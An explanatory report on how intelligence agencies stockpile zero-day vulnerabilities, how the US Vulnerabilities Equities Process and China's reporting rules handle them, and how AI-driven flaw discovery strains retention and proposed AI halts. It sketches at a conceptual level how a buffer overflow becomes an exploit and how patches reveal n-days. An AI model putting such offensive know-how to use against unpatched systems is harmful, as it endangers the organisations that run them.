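# Intelligence agencies' zero-day stockpiles as an obstacle to halting AI over its hacking ability

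## Zero-day stockpiles and AI halts: the background

Intelligence agencies collect secret flaws in widely used software and use them to break into the computers of the people and governments they spy on. Since the start of 2025, AI systems have become good at finding such flaws too. Some proposals for controlling AI would stop the training or use of a system once its hacking ability reaches a set level. Agencies would have to consent to such a halt, or at least hold back, because an agency that secretly kept building or using the system would defeat it. Agencies also have a stake in what level triggers a halt, because a halt would change how they find new flaws and how long their existing ones remain usable.

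### From flaw to patch: an invented example

Suppose a company called Harrow sells Courier, a program that offices use to send each other large files. In 2021 a Harrow programmer writes the code that receives a file's name and copies it into a 256-character slot in memory, but forgets to check that the name fits. Ordinary users never notice, because they don't give files names that long. But a 400-character name overwrites the memory next to the slot, and someone who chooses the right characters can make the server run their own instructions. Courier now has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. The mistake is common. The AI company Anthropic (2026) reports that its models found a real overflow of this kind in the FreeBSD operating system, which let a stranger run code on a machine without logging in.

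In March 2024 an analyst at an intelligence agency reads Courier's code and spots the missing check. Harrow does not know about this vulnerability, so there is no patch (a change to the program that removes the flaw). Such a vulnerability is called a zero-day. The analyst cannot do much with the knowledge alone, so she spends three weeks writing a program that sends exactly the right 400 characters to every version of Courier in use. That program is an exploit, meaning working code or a technique that uses a vulnerability.

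The agency can now tell Harrow about the flaw or keep it secret, which is known as retention. In the United States, an interagency review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs that choice. In this example, the agency retains the flaw and adds it and its exploit to its stockpile, the zero-days and exploits that a state holds in secret. For nineteen months, the agency reads files on a foreign ministry's Courier server.

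In October 2025, a university researcher who doesn't know of the agency's work finds the same missing check. This is called rediscovery, and the agency cannot prevent it. The researcher reports the flaw to Harrow. Under the industry convention Anthropic describes, a finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update. Harrow ships its patch in a month. The patch is a few lines of code that compare the length of the name with the size of the slot.

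From that day the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it can still be exploited, because many offices take weeks to install the patch and some never do. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of Courier, work out from the changed lines what was wrong, and write an exploit that works against unpatched offices. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an n-day. The agency can still use it to get into targets that haven't installed the patch, and so can any criminal who has read the patch. If the foreign ministry has competent administrators, the agency can no longer use the flaw against it.

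Some published figures are based on a narrower definition of "zero-day". The Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. Courier's flaw would be counted only if somebody caught the agency using it. Public tallies of zero-days therefore measure detected use and reveal very little about the size of any government's stockpile.

### What agencies use zero-days for

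Intelligence agencies use zero-days mostly to spy. Google's researchers counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 by states and criminals together, and Security Affairs' *Google GTIG*, a news report on that count, says espionage groups linked to China were the most prolific state actors. Those groups often targeted networking equipment and edge devices, the routers and firewalls that sit between an organisation and the internet, because intruders can keep access to them for a long time. Governments without their own specialists can buy finished spyware from firms such as Intellexa. Sabotage is rarer. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a worm that used four zero-days to damage Iran's nuclear programme and came to light in 2010. Agencies also use zero-days to test the defences of their own government's networks.

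All of these uses depend on the maker not knowing about the flaw. A zero-day still works for its owner after a thief copies it, but a single email to the maker can make every copy useless. Using a zero-day also risks exposing it, because the target may record the attack and share the recording. That is a reason to save the best exploits for the most important targets.

Secrecy also leaves the agency's own country exposed. Courier runs in the foreign ministry, but also in hospitals, banks and ministries at home, which stay open to attack for as long as the agency says nothing. A century ago this conflict hardly arose. When the Allies broke the German Enigma cipher, they did not weaken their own cipher machine, which had a separate design. Today both sides of most conflicts run the same operating systems and phones, so a government that leaves a hole in its adversary's software usually leaves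 the same hole in its own.

### NOBUS

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying, uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that it believes only the United States can exploit. Keeping such a weakness secret seems to carry little risk. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but still takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" to use. If no adversary has that much computing power, Hayden reasoned, the agency has no legal or ethical duty to get the flaw fixed. A flaw may also be out of adversaries' reach because exploiting it takes money, rare skill or physical access to the cables that carry the world's communications.

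The argument is sound if its premise is true, but the premise is a guess about other people's abilities, and the NSA has not always guessed well or kept to the standard. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the agency. Some needed no special resources, and attackers later used one, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, which did damage around the world. Flaws that an agency buys also fit the label poorly, because the seller can sell them again.

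AI affects the part of NOBUS that depends on skill. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that engineers with no formal security training had asked its model Claude Mythos in the evening for a way to run code on a remote machine, and had woken up to a complete, working exploit. Goldstein recounts this in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations.

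### What AI could find by late 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of this ability. On 7 April 2026 it instead started Project Glasswing, which gave a version called Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count, which stood at 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629. On 22 May the figures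 had been 1,596 reported and 97 patched, according to a copy kept on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026).

These numbers have critics. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks exploited flaws, found in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 individual entries in Anthropic's ledger were marked as fixed, and more than 1,600 were marked as duplicates. It also notes that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. The real number of fixes could therefore be higher or lower than reported. Discovery has clearly run far ahead of repair, at least in open-source software, and repair is what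 harms someone holding a secret flaw.

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, takes the figure from VulnCheck, which believes researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. That claim is hard to verify. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, VulnCheck could identify only 1,061 flaws from the first half of the year as AI discoveries, about 3% of that period's total. Attackers had used 14 of those, or 1.3%. For all flaws the share was 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

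A falling share of a fast-growing total can still mean more attacks. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that, by Google's count, attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, not to a flood of new zero-days. However, Google had announced in May that its researchers had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped to develop. Like the zero-day counts, these figures don't include agencies' undetected use of flaws.

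### What a halt would stop

A halt of this kind has a trigger, the condition that sets it off. A legislature, the parties to a treaty, a regulator with delegated powers, or a company binding itself could write that condition, and the choice among them determines who can later relax it. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it wrote the rule, ran the tests and enforced the result itself. Whoever drafts a public rule must also decide whether it binds the intelligence services or exempts their activity on national-security grounds.

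Somebody must then measure whether a model has met the condition. The simplest way is to use a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. If a law had set its condition at half the CyberGym problems, models would have met it between those dates.

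The developer or an outside laboratory can run such a test, but graders can only mark a model against flaws they already know. If the trigger concerns flaws that nobody has reported, the graders must check each claimed discovery by hand, which few people can do. Anthropic found over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and could review only about 6,000 of them. Signals intelligence agencies employ many of the people who can do this work. Unlike outside laboratories, they also have a private list of real flaws that vendors have not yet found.

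Discussions of "pausing AI" often confuse training halts with access suspensions, but an agency would lose different things under each. A training halt stops the training of more capable models and leaves existing models in use. An access suspension stops some or all users from using an existing model.

Suppose the agency with the Courier exploit also uses a current AI model to search for flaws. Under a training halt, it would keep that model and go on finding flaws at its present rate. It would give up the next model, and perhaps its lead over a foreign service whose government has not halted. The software makers would also keep their models and go on scanning, so the missing check in Courier would be as likely to be discovered as before.

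An access suspension cuts users off from tools they already have. If it covers the agency, analysts lose on the first day a system that current operations may depend on. If it covers Harrow and the university researcher but not the agency, fewer people look for the missing check, and the agency's exploit will probably last longer. The effect therefore depends largely on whom the suspension covers, and a developer can define that group quite precisely. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic sorted the users of its bug-finding models into three tiers of access in October 2026. Governments have also used suspensions, most notably when the United States suspended two AI models in June 2026.

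### The difficulty

Intelligence agencies have a conflict of interest in judging how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. It helps a great deal to know which flaws are not yet public, how hard they were to find, and what an attacker could do with them. The agencies know more about this than almost anyone, but they also benefit from the model's ability, because a model that finds zero-days can add to their stockpiles.

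Suppose the NSA examines a new model and reports that it falls short of the trigger for a halt. The report may be correct, but the agency may also want to keep using the model. If the NSA instead reports that the model is dangerous and that the public should lose access, the same doubt applies, because a suspension confined to the public would protect the agency's existing exploits. Outsiders who cannot see the stockpile cannot easily tell whether either report is honest, and the agency cannot show them the stockpile without destroying its value. It is unclear whether anyone can write a halting condition that draws on what the agencies know, that they would accept, and that they could not quietly defeat.

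## How the United States decides whether to keep a vulnerability secret

An American agency that finds a zero-day is not supposed to decide alone whether to keep it secret. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) requires it to submit the flaw to other departments, including some that defend computers. The "equities" are the competing interests in the flaw, such as spying, defence, law enforcement and commerce. The current rules are in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter. The default is to tell the maker about the flaw, and an agency can keep it secret only if the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

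The charter is presidential policy. The journalist Kim Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that Congress has put only a reporting duty into law, so an administration can rewrite everything else as long as it notifies the intelligence committees.

### From submission to decision

Suppose the analyst who found the missing check in Courier works for the NSA, and she confirms the flaw on Monday 4 March 2024. The charter applies to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, so the NSA must submit this one as soon as it can. The NSA also serves as the VEP's secretariat, which receives a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or retain the flaw.

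The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Those agencies then have five more business days, until 12 March, to say whether they have a stake in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation. If the NSA wants to keep the flaw secret and the Department of Homeland Security objects because American hospitals run Courier, the two agencies and the secretariat have seven business days, until 21 March, to reach agreement.

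If the agencies can't agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. Ten departments and agencies sit on it: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, Energy, Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command) and Commerce. The agency that found the flaw can bring experts to argue its side. If the board can't agree either, it votes. The vote is final unless an agency that lost contests it before the National Security Council.

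If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the NSA should tell Harrow, Courier's maker, within seven business days where possible. It must then follow up so that the board can judge whether Harrow's response is good enough. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year until it chooses to disclose the flaw, or the flaw becomes public or is patched. In the Courier example, the NSA kept the flaw for nineteen months, so the board would have reviewed it once. If an agency learns in the meantime that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, it must tell the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

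According to Zetter, the board can also compromise by warning only selected organisations, limiting how agencies may use the flaw, or telling the maker about it by unspecified "indirect means".

The charter groups the considerations into defensive, intelligence and law-enforcement, commercial, and diplomatic ones, and members are supposed to judge how common the product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. Michael Daniel (2014) gave an earlier and plainer account in *Heartbleed*, a blog post he wrote as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. It lists nine things he wanted to know whenever an agency proposed to keep a flaw secret. He asked how widely critical systems used the product, how much risk the unpatched flaw created, how much harm an enemy or criminal could do with it, and whether the government would notice if someone were using it. He also asked how badly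 the government needed the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. His other questions were whether the agency could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it, how likely someone else was to find it, and whether anyone could fix it.

Nobody has published a method for turning the answers into a decision. Katie Moussouris, who worked on security strategy at Microsoft and now runs Luta Security, told Zetter that no reliable formula exists. Even Microsoft struggles to count the resellers that have built a piece of its code into medical devices or cash machines, and the government knows less about Microsoft's products than Microsoft does.

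### Flaws the board may never see

The main gap in the process concerns flaws obtained under agreements with private sellers or foreign partners. Under the charter, these agreements can limit the government's freedom to disclose. Zetter goes further and says that flaws an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, or receives from a foreign agency under a memorandum of understanding, are exempt from review. If the charter's milder wording is right, the board might still discuss such a flaw, but the product's maker probably doesn't hear about it in either case. The agency must report the exclusion to the board's chair, and all members learn how many flaws each agency has excluded.

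A seller insists on secrecy mainly because it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exclusion is therefore most likely to apply when other buyers have bought the flaw or soon will, which is when leaving it unpatched in American systems is most dangerous.

The FBI provided a public example in 2016, when it ended a court fight with Apple over a locked iPhone by buying a way into the phone. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details of the method, so it had nothing to submit for review. The Intercept (2016) reported the purchase in an article on former White House officials who thought the government was losing public trust by staying silent about the review process.

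### Heartbleed, EternalBlue and the charter

Officials developed the process in 2008 and 2009, and it took effect in 2010 as a secret policy. It hardly worked for several years. Daniel told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, under its own procedure, and that the cases were not reaching the National Security Council.

The public learned of the process through a dispute over Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers announced in April 2014. Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt their traffic, and had been in the code since 2012. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that the agencies had learned of Heartbleed when everyone else did, and that they would have disclosed it if they had known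 earlier. To support this, the office revealed that a formal process existed and was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws.

Daniel published his blog post later that month. He agreed that a huge secret stockpile would not be in the national interest if it left Americans unprotected. But he argued that if the government gave up the practice completely, it would lose intelligence that could stop a terrorist attack or expose worse flaws that foreign hackers already had. He did not mention the years in which agencies had ignored the policy.

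In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's tools. One worked against Cisco firewalls that the company had stopped selling in 2009 but that customers still used. It gave attackers passwords for decrypting private traffic. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016) that Cisco would have fixed the flaw years earlier if the NSA had kept its promise to warn American companies. Some of the published flaws seemed to date from 2013, and Techdirt's *Why The NSA's Vulnerability Equities Process Is A Joke* (2016) asked why the agency had not warned the makers then, if it knew that outsiders had its exploits.

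EternalBlue did far more damage. It exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing and required no action from the victim, so malware could use it to spread from machine to machine. Former officials told reporters that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. The WannaCry ransomware used it in May, disrupting hospitals across Britain, and NotPetya used it in June.

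Critics of retention usually start with this case, and it supports them, though not straightforwardly. The flaw was no longer a zero-day when WannaCry struck, because Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the victims had not installed it. A warning in 2012 would have given them five years instead of two months. If the former officials are right about the dates, the NSA also began using the flaw when, by Daniel's account, no other agency was checking its decisions. The attackers did not have to find the flaw or write an exploit, because the NSA had done both and then lost control of its exploit. None of Daniel's nine questions deals with the chance that an agency will lose its own tools.

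After the attacks, Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, defended keeping vulnerabilities secret. He argued that disclosing every flaw would be dangerous and would not make networks secure. Schneier replied in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* that hardly anyone disagrees with Ledgett's broader point that security takes more than finding and disclosing flaws.

The Trump administration published the charter that November. The Washington Times (2017) connected the release to public concern about hoarding and about the attacks that used the lost tools. There is some evidence that the NSA's habits changed too. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, instead of exploiting it. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports that the agency won praise for this but warns against drawing broad conclusions from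 it. An agency can safely publicise the flaws it discloses, and outsiders cannot compare them with the ones it keeps.

### The published numbers

For years the government's main statistic was that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through the process, but it did not say how many flaws that was. A law passed in 2019 requires an unclassified count every year, but only one has appeared so far, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Senator Ron Wyden put the single-page document online shortly before the Biden administration ended. It records 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years and then reconsidered.

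The page gives no figure for flaws that the board kept or that agencies excluded. The law also requires reporting how many disclosed flaws the makers then patched, but the page lists this number as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. This seems inconsistent with the charter, which says the agency that discloses a flaw is supposed to follow up with the maker.

Combining the two statistics gives a speculative estimate of the stockpile's size. If 29 new disclosures were 90% of the year's new cases, the board handled about 32 and kept about 3. Zetter cites a 2017 RAND study in which one set of zero-days generally lasted seven years or more. If the board kept three new flaws a year and each lasted seven years, the stockpile would hold about twenty.

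This is close to an independent estimate from 2016. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, used interviews, public documents and budget information to estimate that the NSA held dozens of flaws, as Fortune (2016) reported. When he asked an audience at the Defcon hacker conference how many the agency held, most people guessed hundreds.

The agreement may be a coincidence. The 90% claim is older than the 39 disclosures, and it may count flaws that agencies used for years before giving them up. A board that keeps only three flaws a year also cannot go on releasing ten reconsidered ones annually, so either 2023 was unusual or the board used to keep more. None of these calculations includes flaws that agencies bought under secrecy agreements. "Dozens" is a reasonable guess for the stockpile before AI, but there is little evidence for it, and there is no comparable estimate for 2026.

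Congress receives a classified version with the number of flaws submitted, excluded and disclosed. Wyden's office told Zetter that even this is not enough for proper oversight. An aide said the public doesn't know how often the agencies vote unanimously, or how often those that hack outvote those that defend.

Britain has a similar arrangement, the Equities Process, which its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described publicly in 2018. It also defaults to disclosure, and officials weigh the value of the intelligence against the risk to British users. GCHQ runs the process, with its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, taking a leading part, whereas the American board brings together separate departments. Since 2022, regulations have put the British process under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the intelligence agencies independently. The United States has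 no such outside check, and an American agency answers only to the other agencies on the board, the White House and, after the fact, congressional committees.

### When a model finds the flaw

Officials wrote the charter for flaws that people found one at a time. How it applies to flaws found by an AI model depends on who runs the model and whom they tell.

If the NSA runs a model over Courier's code and the model finds the missing check, the NSA must submit the flaw because it is new to the government, just as if the analyst had found it by reading. Discoveries by models are likely to become common. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

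It is less clear when the duty to submit begins. Anthropic has found that a model produces candidate flaws faster than people can check them. An agency with a similar backlog could check only the candidates in software that its targets use, and argue that it doesn't yet *know* of any vulnerability among the rest. Any vulnerabilities there would stay open without anyone having decided to keep them secret.

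The terms on which the agency gets the model could matter too. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order the president signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers volunteer to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order allows for nondisclosure terms, which are presumably meant to protect the developer's secrets, not to hide bugs in other companies' products. But a loosely worded agreement might cover whatever the government learns by running the model, and an agency could then claim the charter's exception for contracts. The order does not mention the VEP, so it does not rule this out.

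The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) binds the government and its contractors, so it does not cover a private laboratory that finds a vulnerability with its own model. Anthropic reports its findings to software maintainers voluntarily, and a company that kept its findings secret would not be violating the VEP charter.

The hardest case is a flaw that a laboratory shares with an agency. The original secret policy, which the government released with heavy redactions as *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), expressly covered flaws that the private sector or foreign allies disclosed to the government. The 2017 charter is more ambiguous. Its opening sentence applies to flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", which would include a laboratory's tip, but the next sentence concerns disclosing flaws "discovered by" the government. The broader reading seems better, since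 the process exists to decide what to do with knowledge from any source. Even so, a laboratory that shared a flaw under a secrecy agreement could prevent the board from deciding whether to disclose it.

More often the laboratory will tell the maker at about the same time, which leaves the board nothing to decide. But if Harrow needs a month to write its patch and the foreign ministry needs another to install it, the agency still knows a working way in for two months. A steady supply of such tips could replace part of a stockpile without the board ever voting to retain anything.

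### Thousands of findings

Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported about 3,500 flaws to open-source maintainers, roughly 30 every working day. If one agency found flaws at that rate and disclosed them through the VEP, by the second day it would have disclosed more than the whole government did in fiscal 2023. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, Anthropic's programme had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects by July. Reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of those they checked.

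Whether the process would break down depends on how many flaws the agencies want to keep. If they agree to disclose nearly everything, most cases will end without a meeting, and the work will be mostly clerical. Thirty flaws each working day is about 7,500 a year, so if the agencies want to keep 10%, in line with the old statistic, the board would have 750 to consider, or more than 60 at each monthly meeting. The following year, all those still secret would come back for review, along with 750 more. No board of senior officials could weigh Daniel's nine questions for that many flaws. It would probably come to rely on the recommendation of the agency that submitted the flaw, which usually wants to use it.

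Maintainers' capacity to patch limits what disclosure can achieve, and they already patch far fewer flaws than Anthropic reports to them. An agency that disclosed thousands more would add to the same queue, often for the same volunteers. The charter sets a deadline for telling the maker about a flaw but not for fixing it.

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the process for deciding which flaws to retain for offensive operations must change because AI will find many more flaws. Neither is a habitual critic of the process, since Daniel helped to run it and Healey had defended it against exaggerated claims about hoarding. They also point out that agencies do not always argue for secrecy, as the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the makers to know.

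An earlier article by Healey, *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), gives a reason to put more weight on defence. Healey recalls January 2003, when a worm called SQL Slammer spread so fast that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week. He thinks AI may soon make widespread flaws, rather than deceptive intrusions, the main cause of incidents again. If he is right, leaving a common product unpatched will do more harm than it did when the charter was written.

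The security firm Rapid7 also calls for updating the VEP, as part of a longer list of AI policies. *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, a law-journal article by Willcockson that predates the current models, proposed putting the process into law and designing it for a government that finds more flaws each year. A statute would at least stop an administration from quietly reversing the default. Healey told Zetter he could imagine the Trump administration making such a reversal and keeping flaws "unless there is a reason to disclose".

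Melissa Hathaway, who advised Presidents Bush and Obama on cybersecurity, is more concerned with repair. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of her article. She calls for governments, software makers and emergency responders to coordinate large-scale patching and to invest in automated repair before adversaries find the same flaws. Her proposal addresses the backlog of unpatched software, which a better retention board would not shorten. Faster repair would also shrink agencies' stockpiles, since it removes the flaws they hold along with everyone else's.

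### Gold Eagle

The government has built something closer to Hathaway's idea. The June executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle. Companies and open-source groups can send in the flaws they find. Officials check them, try to keep organisations from scanning the same code, and decide which repairs are most urgent. Gold Eagle was already receiving reports by the launch. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, promising coordination at a scale "never seen before".

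In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) found experts who thought the promises made for Gold Eagle were overblown, though they accepted that it could help organisations choose what to patch first. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the next year's budget. Moussouris's company, Luta Security, objects that finding bugs was never the bottleneck and that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for whoever breaks in. The security objection is serious because the NSA lost control of the exploits that the Shadow Brokers leaked, despite trying hard to protect them, and a clearinghouse has to share its contents with many organisations to be useful.

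Gold Eagle, which the NSA helps to run, gives the government early notice of flaws in widely used software. The launch announcement is all about patching, but neither it nor the executive order bars an intelligence agency from exploiting a flaw between the day a company reports it and the day users install the patch. Neither document specifies whether these reports must go through the VEP. On the broader reading of the charter, a flaw that its maker does not yet know about would have to, but putting every report before ten agencies would slow down a system that is supposed to be fast.

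The same order has the NSA's director decide, by a classified test, which AI models can hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA, which already runs the VEP's secretariat and has the most to gain from keeping vulnerabilities secret, now also advises the clearinghouse. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the clearinghouse will succeed only if industry trusts it enough to share what it finds. A company that suspects the NSA's hackers will see its report before the maker does can easily avoid the clearinghouse by reporting to the maker directly, or by using one of the state and private schemes that the law-firm briefing *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) mentions as alternatives.

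## How China's rules send vulnerability reports to the state

The American review covers only flaws that the government already knows about, and companies can choose whether to share theirs. In China, a company that makes software or hardware for the local market must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about any flaw in its products. It has two days from learning of the flaw, so it often has to report before a patch exists. This rule took effect on 1 September 2021 as part of the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. The ministry issued the regulations that July with the country's internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Until then, only voluntary national standards dealt with the subject, according to a commentary on an early draft by Conventus Law (2019).

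### Who must report

*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out the duties of each group. Makers have the heaviest duties. A maker must keep a channel open for reports from outsiders, check each suspected flaw, fix it promptly and warn its customers. It must also report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, whether its own staff or someone else found it. Under the 2021 rules, a maker that refused to correct a breach could be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), and the manager responsible could also be fined.

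People who find flaws in other companies' products have no such duty. The rules only encourage them to tell the maker and to file the flaw with one of four state databases. But finders may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless the maker and the authorities agree. They also may not release tools for exploiting flaws, exaggerate the danger, or give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the maker. During major national events, they need police approval to publish anything about a flaw.

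A Chinese researcher who wants a foreign product fixed can therefore tell the maker, and if the rules cover that maker, it has two days to report the flaw to the state. Many researchers instead report through bug bounty platforms, which pass flaws to companies and pay the finders. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris warned that if Western platforms complied with the rules to keep their Chinese researchers, they would have to hand over those reports too, even when the product was not Chinese.

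Some accounts describe a broader duty. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says both companies and researchers must submit every vulnerability they discover. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, think companies must also report flaws in products they only use. The narrower reading fits the law firm's summary better, but the authorities have since reportedly punished a company for not making a report that would be optional under this reading.

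The rules' official aim is defensive. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarises it as getting flaws patched and published in good time and helping users protect themselves. Many of the rules serve that aim. Researchers elsewhere also usually wait for a patch before publishing, and Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, told The Record that the rules partly write responsible disclosure into law. He found the two-day deadline most troubling.

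### The path of one report

Suppose the university researcher who finds Courier's missing check in October 2025 works in Shanghai, and Harrow sells Courier in China. She emails Harrow on Monday 13 October. Harrow must report the flaw to the ministry by Wednesday 15 October, and its patch comes out about four weeks later. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how far it reaches. A skilled reader could learn from these details where to look, although they fall short of an exploit. Once the NSA's analyst knew where to look, she needed only three weeks to write her exploit.

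The report goes into a database that the ministry opened on the day the rules took effect. The ministry doesn't publish the entries. Cary and Del Rosso found that only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number could log in, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

Under the rules, the ministry then passes the report to a notification centre run by the police ministry and to CNCERT, the national team that responds to computer emergencies. SESEC says this happens when the report is filed, while Cary and Del Rosso say only that it happens at some point afterwards. The timing matters because an intelligence service that received the report three weeks late would have one week left to use it.

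CNCERT has its own, older database, meant to help defenders. It shares the contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them in the security services they offer customers. One partner is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that investigators have linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. A third is a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies "attack and defense" in long-running intrusions of the kind states carry out.

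Cary and Del Rosso reconstructed this path from the regulations, the charter of CNCERT's database and membership lists. These documents show that the ministry must send its reports to CNCERT, and that the MSS's Beijing office belongs to a group that receives CNCERT's data. They do not show how quickly a report arrives or how much technical detail it still contains. Cary and Del Rosso also could not establish which companies can read which reports in the ministry's own database, but they found that 48 of the 103 companies on its membership lists also supply flaws to the MSS.

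If Harrow's report reaches the MSS in October, the NSA and the MSS would both know the same way into Courier for several weeks. While the NSA continued to read the foreign ministry's files, the MSS could be reading those of American hospitals. Because the Chinese database is closed, the NSA would not learn from the report that anyone else had found the flaw, so its review board would have no new reason to reconsider keeping it secret.

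### A steady supply of short-lived flaws

A flaw that Harrow has reported stays useful to a spy only until customers install the patch. Cary and Del Rosso cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that makers took an average of nine days to patch reported flaws in 2018 and 2019. The two-day rule therefore gives the state many flaws that it can use only briefly. The rule can't easily produce an exploit that lasts seven years unless makers are very slow to patch.

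The MSS has a better source of long-lived flaws. Its 13th Bureau runs a second national database, usually known as the CNNVD, and recruits private security companies to support it. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The number of companies in all tiers grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso added up the membership requirements and concluded that the companies together employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones.

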